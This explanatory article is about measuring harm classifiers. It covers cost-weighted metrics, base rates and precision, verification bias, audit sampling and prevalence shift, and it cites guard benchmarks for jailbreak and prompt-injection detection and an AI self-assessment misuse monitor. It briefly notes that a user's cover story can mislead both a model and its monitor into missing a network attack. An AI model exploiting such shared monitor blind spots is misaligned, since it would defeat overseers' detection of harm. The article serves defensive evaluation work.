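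The cost ratio implied by Youden's J depends on the base rate. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) used Youden's J to choose what it calls the optimal threshold for three classifiers of toxic text, tested on 100 harmful and 100 benign examples. That threshold is optimal for a *k* of 1 on the balanced test set, but for a *k* of 999 at the running example's base rate. The developer's customers have cost ratios between these two values. Smits thinks Youden's J can still make sense when a health system screens for a rare disease and a positive result only sends somebody to a doctor.

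### The bounded Brier score

In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) use a medical example to object to the Brier score's even weighting. Surgeons need to know whether a cancer has spread to nearby lymph nodes, as it has in 20% of patients. Removing the nodes is fairly harmless, while missing the spread lets the cancer come back. One test finds 95% of the affected patients but also flags 50% of the others. A second test finds 50% of the affected patients and flags 5% of the others.

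The surgeons should clearly prefer the more sensitive test. But its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.41, against 0.14 for the other test, because most patients are healthy and the sensitive test makes more errors in total. Operating on nobody scores 0.20, and operating on everybody scores 0.80. Part of the gap between the tests comes from treating a yes or no result as a probability of 1 or 0. When Assel and colleagues used the actual chance of spread after each result, the scores were closer, at 0.139 and 0.117, but the sensitive test still scored worse. Its net benefit at a 5% threshold is higher, at 0.169 against 0.098.

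Flores and colleagues accept the objection and limit the average to plausible thresholds. To calculate their bounded Brier score, an evaluator raises every score below the lower limit to that limit and lowers every score above the upper limit to that one. With *y* as the label,

bounded Brier score = [average of (*y* − limited score)² − average of (*y* − limited *y*)²] ÷ width of the range

Within the developer's range, scores of 10% and 90% count the same because every customer would flag both conversations. A harmful conversation that scores 1% counts as missed only for customers whose threshold is above 1%.

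The result is twice the average regret over the range. For a test that only says yes or no, this average is the regret at the midpoint. With limits of 5% and 20%, the midpoint is 12.5%, and the calculation for the lymph node tests is:

- Sensitive test: 0.125 × 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.875 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.059
- Specific test: 0.125 × 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.875 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.093

Doubling these gives the bounded scores of about 0.12 and 0.18 that Flores and colleagues report, so the sensitive test now wins.

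The same calculation works for classifiers A and B, with flagged conversations scored as 1 and all others as 0. The table shows the average regret per million conversations, where lower is better.

| Weighting of thresholds | Classifier A | Classifier B | Flag nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on 50% (accuracy) | 5,045 | 700 | 500 |
| Even from 0% to 100% (Brier score) | 5,045 | 700 | 500 |
| Even from 0.2% to 4.8% (bounded Brier score) | 345 | 415 | 975 |
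| Even over the logarithm of *k* from 20 to 500 (bounded log loss) | 244 | 409 | 985 |

Limiting the range moves A from last place to first. The developer still has to choose how to spread the weight within the range. The bounded Brier score puts a third of the weight on exchange rates between 20 and 30, where B is better, while the bounded log loss puts only an eighth there. For a range as wide as 20 to 500, we think the bounded log loss is more sensible. Either way, an average doesn't help the customers at the low end, who would be better off with B or with a higher threshold.

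Flores and colleagues also tested bounded scores on real data about breast cancer risk. Guidelines set different risk thresholds for women to take the preventive drug tamoxifen, from 1.66% to 3%. The researchers compared three ordinary models with one tuned for a threshold of 2%. The tuned model had a much worse Brier score than the others, 0.0415 against 0.0263. But its bounded Brier score over the disputed range was about 18% better, and it stayed ahead when they moved the limits of the range moderately.

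Averaging regret across users assumes that a missed harm is equally bad for all of them and that only the cost of acting varies. This is reasonable if the developer's customers all look for the same harm but respond with different interventions. If they look for harms of different severity, the assumption fails and those harms need separate scores, as they do with net benefit.

Brier scores are also hard to compare between datasets. A classifier that gives every conversation a score equal to the base rate gets 0.25 on a balanced test set and 0.001 when one conversation in a thousand is harmful. In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, Hoessly (2026) shows that the best achievable expected score can differ even between datasets with the same base rate. If half of all cases are positive, predictions that equal the true probabilities have an expected Brier score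 of 0.25 when every case has an even chance of being positive, and 0 when every outcome is certain in advance. Hoessly recommends comparing Brier scores only within one population and checking calibration separately, because a low Brier score doesn't guarantee good calibration.

### Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate

AI laboratories often report recall at a fixed low false-alarm rate, such as 1% or 0.1%. If every candidate raises the same number of false alarms on the same data, the one with the highest recall is the best for every *k*. This metric also ignores the parts of the ROC curve that nobody would use.

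The ranking can change with the false-alarm rate, though. Suppose A and B are separate models that can each run at other thresholds. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, A catches 90% of harmful conversations and B catches 75%. At 0.1%, A catches 50% and B catches 60%. A laboratory that reports results at only one of these rates hides the change in ranking. If 0.1% of conversations are harmful, customers whose *k* is above 30 should use A at the 1% false-alarm rate, and the others should use B at the 0.1% rate.

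The developer can use the rule from the ROC curve to choose the false-alarm rates at which to report recall. At this base rate, the best operating point is where the curve's slope is about 50 for a *k* of 20 and about 2 for a *k* of 500. Reporting recall at these two points, and at one or two false-alarm rates between them, would cover the customers' needs. Some researchers instead average recall over a range of low false-alarm rates, but Flores and colleagues see no clear reason to treat every rate in such a range as equally likely.

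Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* that a low false-alarm rate can also mean a large number of false alarms, because the rate is a share of all benign cases. Very low rates are also hard to measure. At a 0.1% rate, only about ten of 10,000 benign conversations score above the threshold, so a few unusual ones can noticeably change the measured rate.

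### Precision among the top K flags

When reviewers are scarce, the number of flags is fixed and the operator wants as many of them as possible to catch real harms. Precision among the *K* highest-scoring cases measures this directly. As with F1, the cost ratio doesn't affect how classifiers rank when they all flag the same number of cases. Flores and colleagues show that recall among the top *K* ranks classifiers the same way as precision, since both equal the number of harms caught divided by a constant.

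These metrics don't show whether *K* is sensible. Suppose a team reads 2,000 of the million conversations and finds 700 harmful ones, a precision of 35%. If the next 2,000 contain another 100 harmful ones, reading them would add 19 false alarms per harm caught. All the developer's customers would accept that ratio, so the team should be larger. If instead only one of the last 500 conversations the team now reads is harmful, customers with a *k* below 499 should let it read fewer.

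The test set must also be realistic. The customer above reviews 0.2% of its traffic, which is about three prompts on a benchmark of 1,400. Because 1,100 of the 1,400 are harmful, almost any guard would get all three right.

AUROC can be read as average recall over different values of *K*. Hand shows that if every flag rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the average recall is *b* ÷ 2 + (1 − *b*) × AUROC, which nearly equals AUROC when harm is rare. But an operator whose flag rate varied this way would flag half of all traffic on average, or 500,000 conversations in the running example, which no review team could read.

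### Several numbers instead of one

An evaluator can also leave the weighting to the user. The full version of BELLS-O, by Waibl and colleagues, compares 33 systems on detection, false alarms, speed and price. Some are dedicated guards, and others are general-purpose language models asked to judge whether a text was harmful. The table shows five of the leading results. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a model will process.

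| Task | System | Recall | False-alarm rate | Seconds per prompt | Price per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening outputs | Ministral 3B | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 | $0.014 |
| Screening outputs | Qwen3Guard 8B | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 | $0.086 |
| Screening outputs | GPT-5.2 | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 | $0.950 |
| Finding prompt injections | Lakera Guard | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.21 | free tier |
| Finding prompt injections | PIGuard | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 | $0.019 |

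A customer with even a rough idea of *k* can rule out some of these. At a base rate of 0.1%, choosing Ministral over Qwen3Guard would add about 23,000 false alarms for each extra harm caught, and the difference in recall isn't statistically significant. Choosing Lakera Guard over PIGuard at the same base rate would add about 4,000 false alarms for each extra injection caught. That number falls below 500 only if more than about 0.8% of inputs contain an injection.

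Recall alone is a poor guide to how well a classifier detects jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Lakera Guard had the highest recall, 95.3%, but flagged 81.9% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of jailbreaks and flagged 15.9% of the harmless requests. Newer or larger general models mostly improved by raising fewer false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of the harmless requests, compared with 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, while its recall rose by only about one percentage point.

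Another benchmark, CircleGuardBench, combines accuracy, speed and resistance to attacks into one score. Waibl and colleagues keep these measures separate because a combined score hides which guard is best for a given time limit. A customer could convert price into the same units as net benefit, as is done with the test harm of an MRI scan, but speed is harder to convert. An extra second per message may be unacceptable in a live chat but irrelevant when a company scans yesterday's conversations overnight.

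Adding columns doesn't make each figure more precise. BELLS-O has only 300 benign examples for content moderation, so a rate of 0.3% is about one false alarm. A guard that flags none of the 300 could have a true rate of about 1%, enough for 10,000 false alarms per million conversations. The benign examples are also deliberately clear-cut. In the comparison by Harsh and colleagues, a smaller version of Qwen's guard flagged 46% of safe samples when "controversial" counted as unsafe. Under the same rule, Qwen3Guard flagged none of the benign examples in BELLS-O. The two versions differ in size, but most of the gap probably comes from the borderline web text in the test by Harsh and colleagues.

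The published table also gives just one operating point per system, so a customer with a *k* of 20 sees the same recall and false-alarm rate as one with a *k* of 500. For guards that produce a score, reporting recall at several false-alarm rates would let each customer choose an operating point that suits its *k*.

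## Base rates and the share of flags that are right

The people who handle a classifier's flags see only the flagged cases, and they tend to judge the classifier by the share of those cases that are really harmful. This share, called precision, depends on the base rate of harmful cases as well as on the classifier. The same classifier can therefore have much lower precision at a company where harmful cases are rarer.

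### From error rates to precision

Bayes' theorem gives the precision from the two error rates and the base rate, *b*:

precision = *b* × recall ÷ (*b* × recall + (1 − *b*) × false-alarm rate)

The share of flags that are right is the fraction of all cases that are harmful and flagged, divided by the fraction that are flagged, whether harmful or benign. In the running example, this is 0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.00999), or 8.3%.

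The formula is easier to use in terms of odds:

odds that a flag is right = odds that a case is harmful × (recall ÷ false-alarm rate)

The running classifier's recall is 90 times its false-alarm rate, so at any base rate, a flag multiplies the odds that a conversation is harmful by 90. If one conversation in ten is harmful, the odds rise from 1:9 to 10:1. If one in a thousand is harmful, the odds rise from 1:999 to only about 1:11.

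| Base rate | Harms caught per million | False alarms per million | Precision | False-alarm rate needed for half the flags to be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% | 10% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 0.009% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, while the number of harms caught falls a thousandfold.

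At a base rate of 0.1%, better recall raises precision only slightly. Catching every harmful conversation would raise precision from 8.3% to 9.1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. For half the flags to be right, the classifier could flag only about one in 1,100 benign conversations.

Some deployed systems have lower false-alarm rates than that. The final system built by Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of production traffic, so its false-alarm rate there was at most about 0.05%. But if only one conversation in 100,000 were harmful, at most 2% of those flags could be right.

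A second classifier that checks the first one's flags multiplies the odds again. If the two had the same error rates and made unrelated mistakes, precision in the running example would rise from 8.3% to 89%, and recall would fall to 81%. The real gain is probably smaller, because the second classifier is more likely to flag a benign conversation if the first flagged it by mistake, as might happen with a novelist's questions about poisons.

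### Axelsson's argument about intrusion alarms

Stefan Axelsson applied this calculation to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). An intrusion detector scans a network's activity logs for signs of an attack. Axelsson imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two attacks, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Only 20 of the million records are evidence of an attack.

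If the detector recognises all 20 attack records and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, and 2% of its flags are right. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, only two thirds would be right, or 58% if the detector recognised 70% of the attack records. Axelsson concluded that such a detector is limited mainly by how well it suppresses false alarms, and less by how well it recognises attacks. He also worried that security staff may learn to ignore an alarm that is nearly always false.

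### When low precision is good enough

A classifier with low precision can still be useful. Its flags are worth acting on if the odds that they are right exceed 1 ÷ *k*. This is Hoessly's condition that precision must exceed the threshold, expressed in odds. The running classifier's odds of 1:11 exceed the 1:100 needed for review but fall short of the 1:5 needed for automatic suspension.

An operator can also work out how common a harm has to be before a given classifier is worth using. The odds that a case is harmful must exceed the false-alarm rate divided by the product of recall and *k*. For the classifier in the running example, at least about one conversation in 9,000 must be harmful to justify review, and about one in 450 to justify suspension. At the lowest base rate in the table, one in 10,000, even the review queue would do slightly more harm than good.

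Axelsson's worry about bored staff is a better objection, because this calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful conversation they read. If eleven in twelve conversations are benign, reviewers may start to skim. In the running example, reviewing the queue would remain worthwhile unless they overlooked nearly nine in ten of its harmful conversations. An operator can measure how many they overlook by adding known harmful conversations to the queue.

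A team's capacity to investigate alarms can matter more than how many false alarms it would accept to catch one real harm. In Axelsson's example, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means 1,000 false alarms a day, or 50 for each real attack record. A bank might accept that ratio, but a small site has nobody to investigate that many alarms.

### Precision on a test set

Developers add extra harmful cases to their test sets because a random sample of traffic would contain too few. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a test of an image generator's safeguards. The company wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images, and 685 of the 3,112 resulting images, or 22%, broke its rules. The safeguards caught 658 of the 685, a recall of 96.1%.

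OpenAI warns that such prompts don't reflect ordinary use, and it gives no false-alarm rate. If the safeguards also blocked 1% of the acceptable images, their precision on this test would be 96%. With the same error rates but only one forbidden image per thousand, precision would be 9%.

Even an enriched test can contain too few harmful cases. The generator's "thinking" mode, which reasons before generating an image, produced acceptable images for most of the prompts. To measure recall, OpenAI had to rerun the prompts until it had 464 forbidden images from 6,944 attempts. Finding 464 forbidden images in traffic with a base rate of 0.1% would require labelling about 464,000 images.

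It therefore makes sense to measure recall on an enriched set. Converting the results to the real base rate corrects the mix of harmful and benign cases but not their difficulty. If the harmful prompts are more blatant than those of real attackers, or the benign ones more innocent than real users' requests, the measured error rates will still be wrong.

### Harms that nobody checks

Reviewers read the flagged conversations anyway, so precision is easy to measure on live traffic. Missed harms are much harder to count because nobody reads the conversations that contain them. Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias, which arises when patients who test positive are more likely than others to have the follow-up examination that shows whether they are ill.

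Suppose reviewers in the running example read all 10,890 flagged conversations, and users report ten of the 100 missed harms. The operator then knows of 910 harmful conversations, of which the classifier caught 900. The classifier's recall appears to be 99%, when it is actually 90%.

Checking some of the unflagged conversations helps only if the operator weights the results correctly. Suppose reviewers read all the flagged conversations and a random 1% of the rest. They will find about one missed harm among the 9,891 unflagged conversations they read. If the operator pools everything they read without weighting, recall appears to be 99.9% and the false-alarm rate 50%. Both figures are badly wrong because flagged conversations were a hundred times as likely to be in the pool. Counting each unflagged conversation in the pool 100 times gives the correct estimates of 90% and 1%.

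Public statistics on abuse have the same weakness. ROOST, an organisation that makes free safety tools, points out in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that figures from child-safety hotlines reflect how much companies detect and report. If more companies start using good classifiers, the number of reports may rise even if the amount of abuse stays the same.

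### How many cases to label

Measuring a rare error rate takes a large sample. If a classifier's true false-alarm rate is *p*, the chance that it flags none of *n* benign cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, which gives the rule of three: an evaluator who sees no false alarms in *n* cases can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 ÷ *n*.

To show that a false-alarm rate is below 0.09%, the evaluator needs about 3,300 benign cases without a single false alarm. For the 0.001% in Axelsson's example, it takes 300,000. A classifier with a true rate of 0.045%, half the limit, would fail the first test almost four times out of five by raising at least one false alarm in 3,300 cases. One false alarm raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so the evaluator should plan for a larger sample than the rule suggests.

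Live traffic contains many benign cases but few missed harms. In the running example, about one unflagged conversation in 9,900 is harmful. The 1% sample contains one missed harm, which is consistent with a total of about three to 560 and so with a recall of 99.7% to 62%. To estimate the number of missed harms to within 20%, reviewers would have to read about half of the unflagged traffic, or nearly 500,000 conversations.

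Random sampling is still valuable because it doesn't depend on the classifier and also measures the base rate. Outsiders can use samples too. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates from a sample that Grok, an AI tool on the social network X, produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. In a simple random sample, the estimate for children would rest on less than a hundredth as many images as the overall estimate, so its relative uncertainty would be much larger.

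An operator can get a more precise estimate from the same amount of review by sampling high-scoring conversations more heavily. Weighting each reviewed conversation by one divided by its chance of selection keeps the estimate unbiased. Every conversation needs some chance of selection, or the estimate will miss harms in the lowest-scoring conversations.

Suppose reviewers can read 10,000 unflagged conversations, and 90 of the 100 missed harms are among the 50,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores. The reviewers read 5,000 of those 50,000, counting each as ten, and 5,000 of the remaining 939,110, counting each as about 188. Their estimate of the number of missed harms then has a standard error, or typical size of error, of about 52, compared with 99 for a simple random sample of 10,000.

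The gain depends on how well the scores rank the missed harms. If the top 50,000 requests contained only 50 of the 100 missed harms, the same split would be no better than random sampling. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring requests, where each missed harm found adds 188 to the estimate. Score-weighted sampling is therefore least useful against attackers who have learned to make harmful requests look ordinary.

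Any such audit also means somebody reads thousands of innocent people's conversations. Operators should count that loss of privacy as a drawback of the audit, although without an audit they can't tell how much harm they miss.

### OpenAI's classifier for abuse images

In *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) counted fewer than five commercial classifiers for detecting child sexual abuse images that haven't yet been digitally fingerprinted, and found little standardised documentation of how well they worked. Without that documentation, they argue, safety teams set thresholds wrongly and assign reviewers to the wrong work. Platforms can't easily run their own tests either, because possessing the images is a crime in most countries.

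In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for such images, including AI-generated ones, free to organisations it had vetted. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the main American reporting hotline, helped train and evaluate it. The OpenAI (2026) model card has separate sections on offline evaluation, online evaluation, and how to understand precision in the online results. ROOST, whose review software supported the classifier from its launch, praises the card for explaining why precision on a held-out test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic.

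The main online result, reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), is OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. The company also estimated that an image flagged by the new classifier was about twice as likely to show abuse. The second estimate follows from the first, since the same number of abusive images among 52% as many flags gives 1.9 times the precision.

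This comparison is useful because it requires neither an exchange rate nor a search for missed harms. Both tools screened the same images, so if they found the same number of abusive ones, they had the same recall. The new classifier also raised fewer false alarms, which makes it better for every *k*. False alarms fell by at least 48%, and by more if the old tool was fairly precise. For example, if 40% of the old flags were right, false alarms fell by 80%.

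The comparison doesn't give the recall itself. The result would look the same whether both tools had found 90% of the abusive images or 40%. The comparison also doesn't show that they found the same images.

Three companies that tested the classifier early each measured something different:

| Company | Result reported by Newsroom America | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material | Precision at a high threshold |
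| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often a flag led to a ban |
| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children | Recall for one type of material |

Different base rates could produce the whole gap between the first two results, so they don't show that the classifier worked better for fal. If a flag multiplied the odds of abuse by 90 at both companies, a precision of 72% would imply that about one image in 36 was abusive, and a precision of 25% would imply about one in 270. The results are also hard to compare because a case that doesn't lead to a ban isn't necessarily a false alarm, and fal counted only high-confidence flags. SafetyKit's figure doesn't measure false alarms, so a platform can't use it alone to estimate the size of its review queue.

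*OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main detection signal flagged 61.3% of the abusive images in the test set tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. The miss rate was therefore 39% for images tagged as showing Black people, two and a half to four times the 10% to 16% for the other groups.

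A single recall figure could easily hide this gap. If a tenth of the abusive images had the tag and recall for the rest were 88%, overall recall would be 85%. Reviewing only the flagged images would not reveal it either, because the classifier could be equally precise for every group while missing far more abuse in one. The labelled test set revealed the gap because it included the images that the classifier missed.

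Rodriguez and colleagues caution that if the test set doesn't resemble real material, images of abused Black children may not be more likely to go undetected in practice. They also can't tell whether competing classifiers are better, because no other developer has published such results. We think the gap is large enough to act on in the meantime. If developers train the next classifier mainly on confirmed cases that earlier ones flagged, images of Black children could be underrepresented again, and verification bias would help preserve the disparity.

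Lowering the threshold for all images would catch more abuse in the worst-served group, but it would also add false alarms in every group. More representative training data could improve recall without adding those false alarms. Meanwhile, platform operators who know about the weakness can send more borderline images to reviewers, as François and colleagues suggest for known weak spots in general.

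The classifier also performs worse on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not yet tested it on video. The company has called for shared, independent benchmarks. François and colleagues propose that a trusted body such as the National Center keep a secure test set and run developers' models on it, so that nobody else needs to hold the images. This would make recall comparable between products, but each platform would still have to measure precision on its own traffic.

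### Another classifier as the reference

Human labels are too slow and expensive for some purposes, so developers often treat a stronger classifier's verdicts as the correct answers. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* to evaluate a monitoring method at Anthropic. After Claude answers a user, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. The assessment covers whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, along with a one-sentence explanation. The check takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation and writes only a few more words.

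The reference was a stronger classifier, a language model instructed to look for harm. With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that this classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier. It would equal recall if all the classifier's flags were right and self-assessment caught the harms the classifier missed at the same rate as the ones it found. Otherwise the two figures can differ widely. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful, and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them along with 1,200 benign ones. Self-assessment agrees on 78% of those 2,000 flags, or 1,560. Between 360 and 800 of these could be harmful. Self-assessment may also catch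 anywhere from none to all of the 200 harms that the stronger classifier missed, so its recall could be as low as 36% or as high as 100%.

The false-alarm rate has the same problem if it is measured against the same reference. A harmful conversation that only self-assessment flags counts as a false alarm, so catching harms that the reference missed raises the method's measured false-alarm rate. In this example, self-assessment would flag another 9,980 conversations, 1% of those that the stronger classifier passed, and up to 200 of them could be harmful.

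These are extreme bounds, and agreement can be a good estimate of recall when two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. OpenAI tested two safeguards around its image generator, a model that screens the text of the prompt and another that screens the images, on the same 685 forbidden images. The image screen caught 598, and the prompt screen caught 469 of those. Measured against the image screen's catches, the prompt screen's recall would be 78.4%, close to its recall of 77.2% on all 685. In thinking mode, the two figures were 48.5% and 47.8%.

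The estimates are close, probably because a request can look innocent when the picture doesn't, or vice versa. Two language models that read the same conversation are likely to share more mistakes. If a user has misled Claude into treating an attack on a company's network as an authorised test, the same story may mislead the stronger classifier. A shared miss lowers both models' true recall without reducing their agreement.

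The labels for the 685 images came from a model too. OpenAI had it judge each image ten times and used the consensus, which reduces random errors but doesn't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

Agreement is most useful for deciding whether a cheap classifier can replace an expensive one. An operator that is satisfied with the stronger classifier but can't afford to run it on everything can use the figures of 78% and 94% to estimate what it would lose by switching, which is mostly lower-priority flags. Agreement is a poor guide to whether a new classifier is better than the reference, because the reference scores 100% by definition.

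People can settle that question by reading the conversations on which the two methods disagree. In the example above, they could read a random sample of the 440 conversations that only the stronger classifier flagged and another of the 9,980 that only self-assessment flagged, then estimate how many real harms each method catches that the other misses. If they also read a sample of the conversations that both methods flagged, they can estimate the precision of each. To find harms that both methods missed, they would need to apply the random or score-weighted sampling described earlier to the 988,020 conversations that neither flagged.

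## When the base rate or the classifier changes after deployment

Operators can't rely indefinitely on a classifier's measured recall and precision. Harmful requests may become more common when a new jailbreak spreads, or rarer after a wave of bans, and a developer may update the model that the classifier depends on. Any of these changes can make a well-chosen threshold wrong.

### Correcting scores for a new base rate

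In a prevalence shift, also known as a label shift, the mix of harmful and benign cases changes, but each kind of case looks the same as before. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a model trained in August to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays, using data in which 0.1% of patients have it. In January the same model flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, but it is now more common, so the model's score understates the chance that a patient with an ambiguous X-ray has it.

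In a pure prevalence shift, recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same at any given threshold, but each score now corresponds to a different probability of harm. Bayes' theorem gives the correction:

corrected odds = odds from the score × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

If a guard model was calibrated on a balanced test set, a score of 0.5 means the odds of harm are 1:1. Correcting for the running example's base rate changes those odds to 1:999, or a 0.1% chance of harm. The score thresholds given earlier for such a model, 0.91 for review and 0.995 for suspension, correspond to corrected odds of 1:100 and 1:5.

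The same correction applies if the base rate changes later. The table shows where the thresholds should move if the operator keeps using scores calibrated at a base rate of 0.1%.

| New base rate | Review threshold (*k* = 100) | Suspension threshold (*k* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9.1% | 67% |
| 0.1% (no change) | 1.0% | 16.7% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.9% |

If harm became ten times as common and the operator left the review threshold at 1%, some conversations with a 9% chance of being harmful would go unreviewed.

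The correction carries over any error in the original scores. Pham and colleagues found that public guard models can be badly calibrated on unfamiliar formats, so an operator should check the corrected scores against some labelled cases.

### Estimating the new base rate without labels

The operator usually doesn't know the new base rate, but it can observe the flag rate. If recall and the false-alarm rate haven't changed, then

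new base rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

If a classifier's error rates are known, the base rate can be estimated from the flag rate, even if the classifier is inaccurate or poorly calibrated. In the running example, a rise in the flag rate from 1.09% to 1.89% would mean that the base rate had risen from 0.1% to 1%. Epidemiologists were using this method in the 1960s, and Lipton and colleagues extend it to any number of categories.

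For rare harms, a small error in the false-alarm rate can ruin the base-rate estimate. If the classifier flags 1.1% of benign conversations instead of the assumed 1%, the formula gives a base rate of 0.21%, twice the true figure. If it flags 0.9%, the estimate is negative. Lipton and colleagues warn that their method can produce negative values for rare categories, and they replace those values with zero. The operator would need nearly four million labelled benign conversations to measure the false-alarm rate to within 0.01 percentage points.

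A stricter threshold makes the base-rate estimate more reliable. Classifier B from the decision-curve example catches 60% of harmful conversations and flags 0.1% of benign ones. If its false-alarm rate were also a tenth higher than expected, the estimate would be 0.117%, much closer to the true 0.1%.

Another method, from Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker's *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), estimates the new base rate from the classifier's scores. It starts with the old base rate as its estimate and corrects every score on the new data for that estimate. The average corrected score becomes the next estimate, and the two steps repeat until the estimate stops changing.

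One test used artificial data and a neural network trained on equal numbers of two classes. When one class made up only 10% of the new data, the method estimated its share at 14.7%, compared with 18.1% for the method based on error rates. Correcting the scores raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true base rate. On a diabetes dataset, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 76.3%.

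These results are encouraging for moderate shifts, but the rarest class tested had a base rate of 10%, a hundred times the 0.1% rate of harm in the running example. An error of 4.7 percentage points is tolerable at 10%, but it is 47 times the base rate in the running example, which would make the estimate useless there.

For rare harms, it is better to estimate the base rate by labeling a random sample of flags. If 83 of 1,000 sampled flags are harmful, the classifier is catching about 900 harmful conversations per million. Dividing by its recall of 90% gives a total of about 1,000 harmful conversations per million, with a margin of error of roughly 20%. This estimate doesn't depend on the false-alarm rate, but it assumes that recall hasn't changed.

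### Experiments on medical images

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured what happens when developers ignore a prevalence shift. They trained neural networks for 30 medical tasks, on images ranging from X-rays to microscope slides. They first tested each network on a set with equal numbers of every class, then on sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest.

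Calibration got worse as the class mix moved further from that of the balanced test set. Temperature scaling didn't fix this, because correcting for a prevalence shift requires moving all the scores in one direction. Godau and colleagues added a term that does this and fitted it using the expected class frequencies, which kept the calibration error close to zero. The correction also reduced the cost of wrong decisions by an average of 25%, with all errors weighted equally.

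Thresholds tuned on the balanced set didn't carry over to the new mix. Without recalibration, the F1 score on the new data differed from the original by as much as 0.46. AUROC barely changed, as expected, because it doesn't depend on the base rate. Recalibration seems to be rare in practice, since only one of 53 papers that used the same datasets mentioned it.

The correction still worked when the researchers put moderate errors into the expected frequencies. A follow-up from the same institute, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), reports that the frequencies can be estimated accurately from the data. But the 2023 experiments created each shift by removing images at random from some classes, so the remaining images of each class looked the same as before. In real traffic, the examples within each class may also change.

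### When harmful or benign cases look different

The mix of mild and severe harmful cases can change along with the base rate, and this can change the classifier's miss rate. Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. For example, a test developed on patients with advanced disease usually misses more cases among people with early disease, because their measurements are closer to the cut-off.

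Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, give the example of a family doctor considering a test for bacterial infection. In a study that compared infected hospital patients with people attending an orthopaedic clinic, the test had a recall of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. In the general population, the figures were 72% and 8%. If 10% of the doctor's patients have an infection, 78% of positive results would be right at the first set of rates, but only 50% at the second. Adjusting for the base rate doesn't remove this gap because the error rates have changed too.

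The effect can be large for real tests too. *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters* (Kendall, Denkinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that software for reading chest X-rays detected 96% of people with many tuberculosis bacteria in their sputum and 82% of those with few. A standard blood test for inflammation detected 91% of the first group and 47% of the second.

Guard models probably face a similar problem when developers test them on blatant requests and users send ambiguous ones. Suppose the number of harmful conversations in the running example doubles to 2,000 per million, but the additional ones are milder and the classifier catches only half of those. Recall falls from 90% to 70%. The flag-rate formula, which is still based on 90% recall, gives a new base rate of about 0.155% instead of the true 0.2%.

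Benign cases can change as well. At one American hospital, COVID patients with fevers caused a 43% increase in an algorithm's daily alerts for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, even though true sepsis cases fell. The hospital had to withdraw the algorithm, according to *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare*. An estimate based on the flag rate would have wrongly shown sepsis becoming more common. A chatbot operator could likewise mistake a rise in flags for a rise in harmful requests after a widely reported poisoning, when many curious people ask about the poison.

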